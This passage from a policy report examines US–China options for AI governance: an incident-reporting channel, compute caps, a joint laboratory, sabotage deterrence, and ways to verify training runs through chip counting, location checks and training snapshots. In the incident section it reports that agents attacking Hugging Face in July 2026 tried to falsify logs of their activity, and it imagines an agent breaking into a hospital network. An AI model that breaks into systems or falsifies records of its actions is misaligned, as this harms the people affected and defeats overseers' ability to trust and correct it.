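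Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not say what they would include or give a timetable (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). When NBC asked him what minimal safeguards would involve, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions (Realitatea, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Public reports up to early December don't show that it took place. By then the United States had tightened limits on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in third countries, and Beijing had called this "economic coercion". The presidents still expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December (WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*).

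### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an AI agent built by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's network and shuts it down. Before Washington can warn Beijing, the company has to notice the breach, tell its own government and explain what the agent is doing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would therefore need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents.

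Those rules would have to work quickly. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, gives a frontier developer 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fifteen days is far too long if the other country thinks it is under attack. Some incidents will also take time to discover. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to falsify logs of their activity.

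The governments also need to agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it. If the threshold is too low, officials will have to reveal many minor faults and may stop reading the messages, but if it is too high, a warning could come too late. Triolo suggests that one trigger should be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, which would exclude break-ins that had not yet caused any damage.

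Triolo thinks each side would also need technical staff to answer, perhaps at its existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. By early December, the governments had announced neither a threshold nor the names of the offices involved.

Either government might doubt even a message sent promptly. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, asks how either would convince the other that a break-in was not deliberate, since a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. A warning before the victim has noticed anything is more convincing than an excuse afterwards, and so is practical help, such as technical records that let the victim find and stop the agents. But those records could expose what the agents can do, and Triolo says whether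 the channel survives will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. A working channel could build that habit and stop an accident from becoming a war. It would do little about racing, because the two sides would use it to report failures that crossed a border, not successful progress.

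### A treaty on training or a joint project

A treaty could limit how much computation any developer uses to train a model. Computation is easier to measure than capability, and no developer would fall behind by obeying a cap that also applied to its rivals. If Gan's results for companies carry over to states, they support a cap rather than an agreement to exchange test methods.

A fixed cap on computing power becomes less effective as developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a paper by researchers working with Epoch AI, estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls to a tenth in about 27 months. A cap that kept some dangerous capability out of reach in 2026 might therefore permit it by early 2029. Negotiators would have to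 keep lowering the cap, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Supporters of a cap can reply that developers also use chips for the experiments behind these improvements, so limiting computing power might slow the improvements too.

The idea may never be tested, for political reasons. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Kratsios's statement suggests that the Trump administration would agree.

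States could instead build the most advanced systems together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure international laboratory, with a ban on advanced AI development anywhere else. The partners would not be racing each other, and each could see how careful the project was. Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams that care less about who wins take fewer risks, gives this some support.

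But each partner's researchers would learn how to build the system, and could take that knowledge home to a secret national project. If the partnership then collapsed, no partner would be far behind, which is the balance the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed for nuclear plants, but all would be well placed to race. The ban on outside work would also need as much checking as a training cap. If the laboratory succeeded, whoever controlled it would have enormous power and no competitor to restrain them.

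### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes restraining states through fear of sabotage instead of by agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's project if the rival seemed about to use superintelligence to dominate. It might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, and bomb the data centre if those failed. Each state would expect this and so hold back from seeking dominance.

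They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they recommend that states spell out the steps of escalation and build data centres away from cities. The threat doesn't require trust or a treaty. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, it would lower the payoff for racing alone.

To use the threat, however, a state must know when its rival is getting too close. This is harder to judge than a sudden, visible missile launch, because AI improves gradually and partly through software that satellites cannot detect. Tests of capability are also imprecise, so a state could easily wait too long or attack a project that was never going to succeed. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

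The threat would also give states a reason to bury or scatter their data centres, which would make every other agreement harder to check. It also fits badly with the incident channel, because if an American agent accidentally damaged a Chinese training run, Beijing would have good reason to think the first stage of sabotage had begun.

### Keeping a lead to buy time for safety

The Trump administration's policy is closest to staying ahead of China. Bessent said in November that American companies needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China can buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, but nothing more advanced.

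Another argument for a lead is safety, since a developer that is a year ahead can spend some of that year on precautions without being overtaken. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when developers know one another's capabilities, the leader's precautions grow in proportion to its lead. A lead may also help diplomacy. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks.

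A national lead doesn't automatically give any one company time to pause, though. If OpenAI and Anthropic were both a year ahead of China but a month apart, neither could safely pause for longer than a month on its own. Anthropic's promise to delay if no competitor is close would not apply, because American competitors count too. To use the country's lead for safety work, the government would have to make all its developers slow down together.

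Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that a state project to win the race would undermine its own aim. Such a project assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman draw three dangers from these assumptions.

- A rival that expects to be defeated for good has a strong reason to attack before the project finishes.
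- A state racing to finish first has less time to make sure it can control the system.
- If the project works, the few people who control it could escape the checks of a liberal democracy, which the project was supposed to protect.

If the first assumption is false and superintelligence would not be decisive, the country has much less reason to race. The argument is strong against a government that openly seeks dominance. It is less useful to a government that believes its rival will race regardless, because holding back alone would not remove the danger of defeat or the danger from the rival's haste. Such a government would need evidence that the rival was also holding back.

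Export controls may make that evidence harder to get. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. Foreign governments can trace imported chips through the seller, but they would know much less about chips China made for itself.

### The size of a hidden training run

How hard a breach would be to hide depends on how many chips it requires. Engineers estimate the computation in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) it is trained on, and then by 6. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations, which President Biden's 2023 executive order used as a threshold for reporting.

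The number of H200 chips follows in four steps:

1. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴.
2. Dividing 10²⁶ by 4 × 10¹⁴ gives 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work for one chip, or about 2.9 million days.
3. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,000 chips.
4. Each chip draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that to 1.4 kilowatts, so the site needs about 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 average American homes.

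The same method gives these figures for other runs:

| Operations | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Chips for a one-year run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | 79,000 | 111 MW |

Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, so a full frontier run in late 2026 is probably closer to the bottom row. A run of that size would be very hard to hide. A cheat willing to wait longer and accept an older level of capability could use a site no bigger than an ordinary commercial data centre. Less precise arithmetic could also halve the number of chips needed, and newer chips would reduce it further.

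### Counting and locating chips

Inspectors could start at the factories, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. A standard silicon wafer fits about 60 chips as large as the H200's main processor. If half of them work, making 32,000 working chips takes about 1,100 wafers. A large modern factory can process tens of thousands of wafers a month, so inspectors would need accurate records of output and faults to notice 1,100 missing.

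Each chip could then have a serial number in a register, and inspectors could visit data centres and ask to see chips chosen at random from it. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly moved 32,000 of them. Each random check has a 3.2 per cent chance of picking a missing chip. After *n* checks, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.968ⁿ, which reaches 95 per cent at about 92 checks. For the slower run with 7,900 chips, inspectors would need about 380. Sampling therefore requires few checks, but it can't reveal chips that were never registered, such as smuggled chips or those from an undeclared factory.

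A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is near the server, unless someone has copied the chip's secret key. A slow reply shows very little, because the owner can delay it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software for its customers. An agreement between states would need a location check that owners could not switch off.

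A site that draws 45 megawatts needs heavy power equipment, which satellites can photograph. Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, and removing it by evaporation would take about 1,600 tonnes of water a day. Satellite images can reveal unusual heat, but they can't show what the chips are calculating. The 11-megawatt site would be easier to disguise as a factory, or to place next to one.

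Power use is another clue to whether a declared site is training a model or serving customers. Customer demand rises and falls through the day, whereas a training run tends to keep all its chips busy around the clock. A meter could record the difference, although the owner could hide it by running other work or using batteries.

### Recording what the chips do

A country could cheat without moving any chips, by running a forbidden training job in a declared data centre. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out a way to detect this. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights during training, and the developer would record the data and code it used. An inspector could then take a few snapshots and use the record to repeat short stretches of the training. If the record were false, the repeated training should fail to reproduce the next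 snapshot.

The method requires chips that protect their snapshots from the chips' owner, and a secure site where inspectors can repeat the work without taking away trade secrets. It also depends on someone declaring the training run honestly enough for inspectors to check it, or on inspectors finding snapshots that match no declared run.

Limits on the network between groups of chips might require less access for inspectors. Chips that train a model together must keep sharing their results. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, one full exchange is about 2 trillion bytes. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second would take about 27 minutes to send it, while ordinary training may need several exchanges a minute. The same connection could still carry text to and from many customers, so inspectors could let a data centre run finished models while making it poorly suited to training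 new ones.

Engineers are already finding ways round network limits. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that a method called DiLoCo could train small language models with about 500 times less communication, because separate groups of chips exchange results only occasionally. If this works well on the largest models, network limits will be much less useful.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

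Inspectors can compare all these records with what they see, but they must arrive in time. An annual visit could miss a 90-day run, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a delay of a few months can be enough to make cheating worthwhile. A treaty would need continuous monitoring at declared sites and a right to visit suspicious sites at short notice.

Staff can reveal sites that inspectors don't know about. A secret training run needs people to buy chips, build the site and train the model, and any of them might talk. States could encourage them by offering rewards and refuge. But the Soviet biological weapons programme ran for many years before a defector described it to the West, so states can't count on a whistleblower coming forward within 90 days.

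Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements. For example, an AI inspector might read confidential records inside a sealed facility and report only whether they showed a breach. Both governments would first have to agree that nobody had tampered with the AI.

### What would work on a secret military site

Armies have the strongest reasons to refuse inspectors, and can often punish staff who talk. The methods differ in how much they depend on an army's consent:

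| Method | Use against a secret military site | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Can find large sites, but not identify their work | States already use them for other purposes |
| Trade and payment records | Can trace imported chips, but miss many made at home | States use them to enforce export controls |
| Defectors | Can reveal anything, at an unpredictable time | Familiar from other weapons programmes |
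| Factory accounting | Works if inspectors can enter the factories | On paper for AI chips |
| Location checks | Fail if the army disconnects the chips | Early commercial software |
| Training records on chips | Need access that an army would probably refuse | Research proposal |
| Network limits | Need inspectors to examine the cables | Research proposal |
| Site inspections | Need special rules to protect secrets | Established for nuclear material, not for AI |

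One compromise would limit how many chips an army may keep in closed sites, without checking how it uses them. An army with 1,000 H200s would need almost eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory, without entering military bases. But armed forces also need chips to run models they already have, and they would probably demand far more than 1,000. A limit on training also wouldn't stop an army from copying a finished civilian model onto its own network.

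The Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions would be harder still to check. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have not decided which operations count as major or how much a person must do. No satellite or chip register could show whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or approved it without thinking.

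Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and think a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted by something similar. A state could rehearse with human officers and keep an automatic mode for wartime. To detect this, its rival would have to rely on spies, or on military exchanges in which each side explained its procedures. In September, China and the US agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Those contacts would let officers ask about an alarming event, although they would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.
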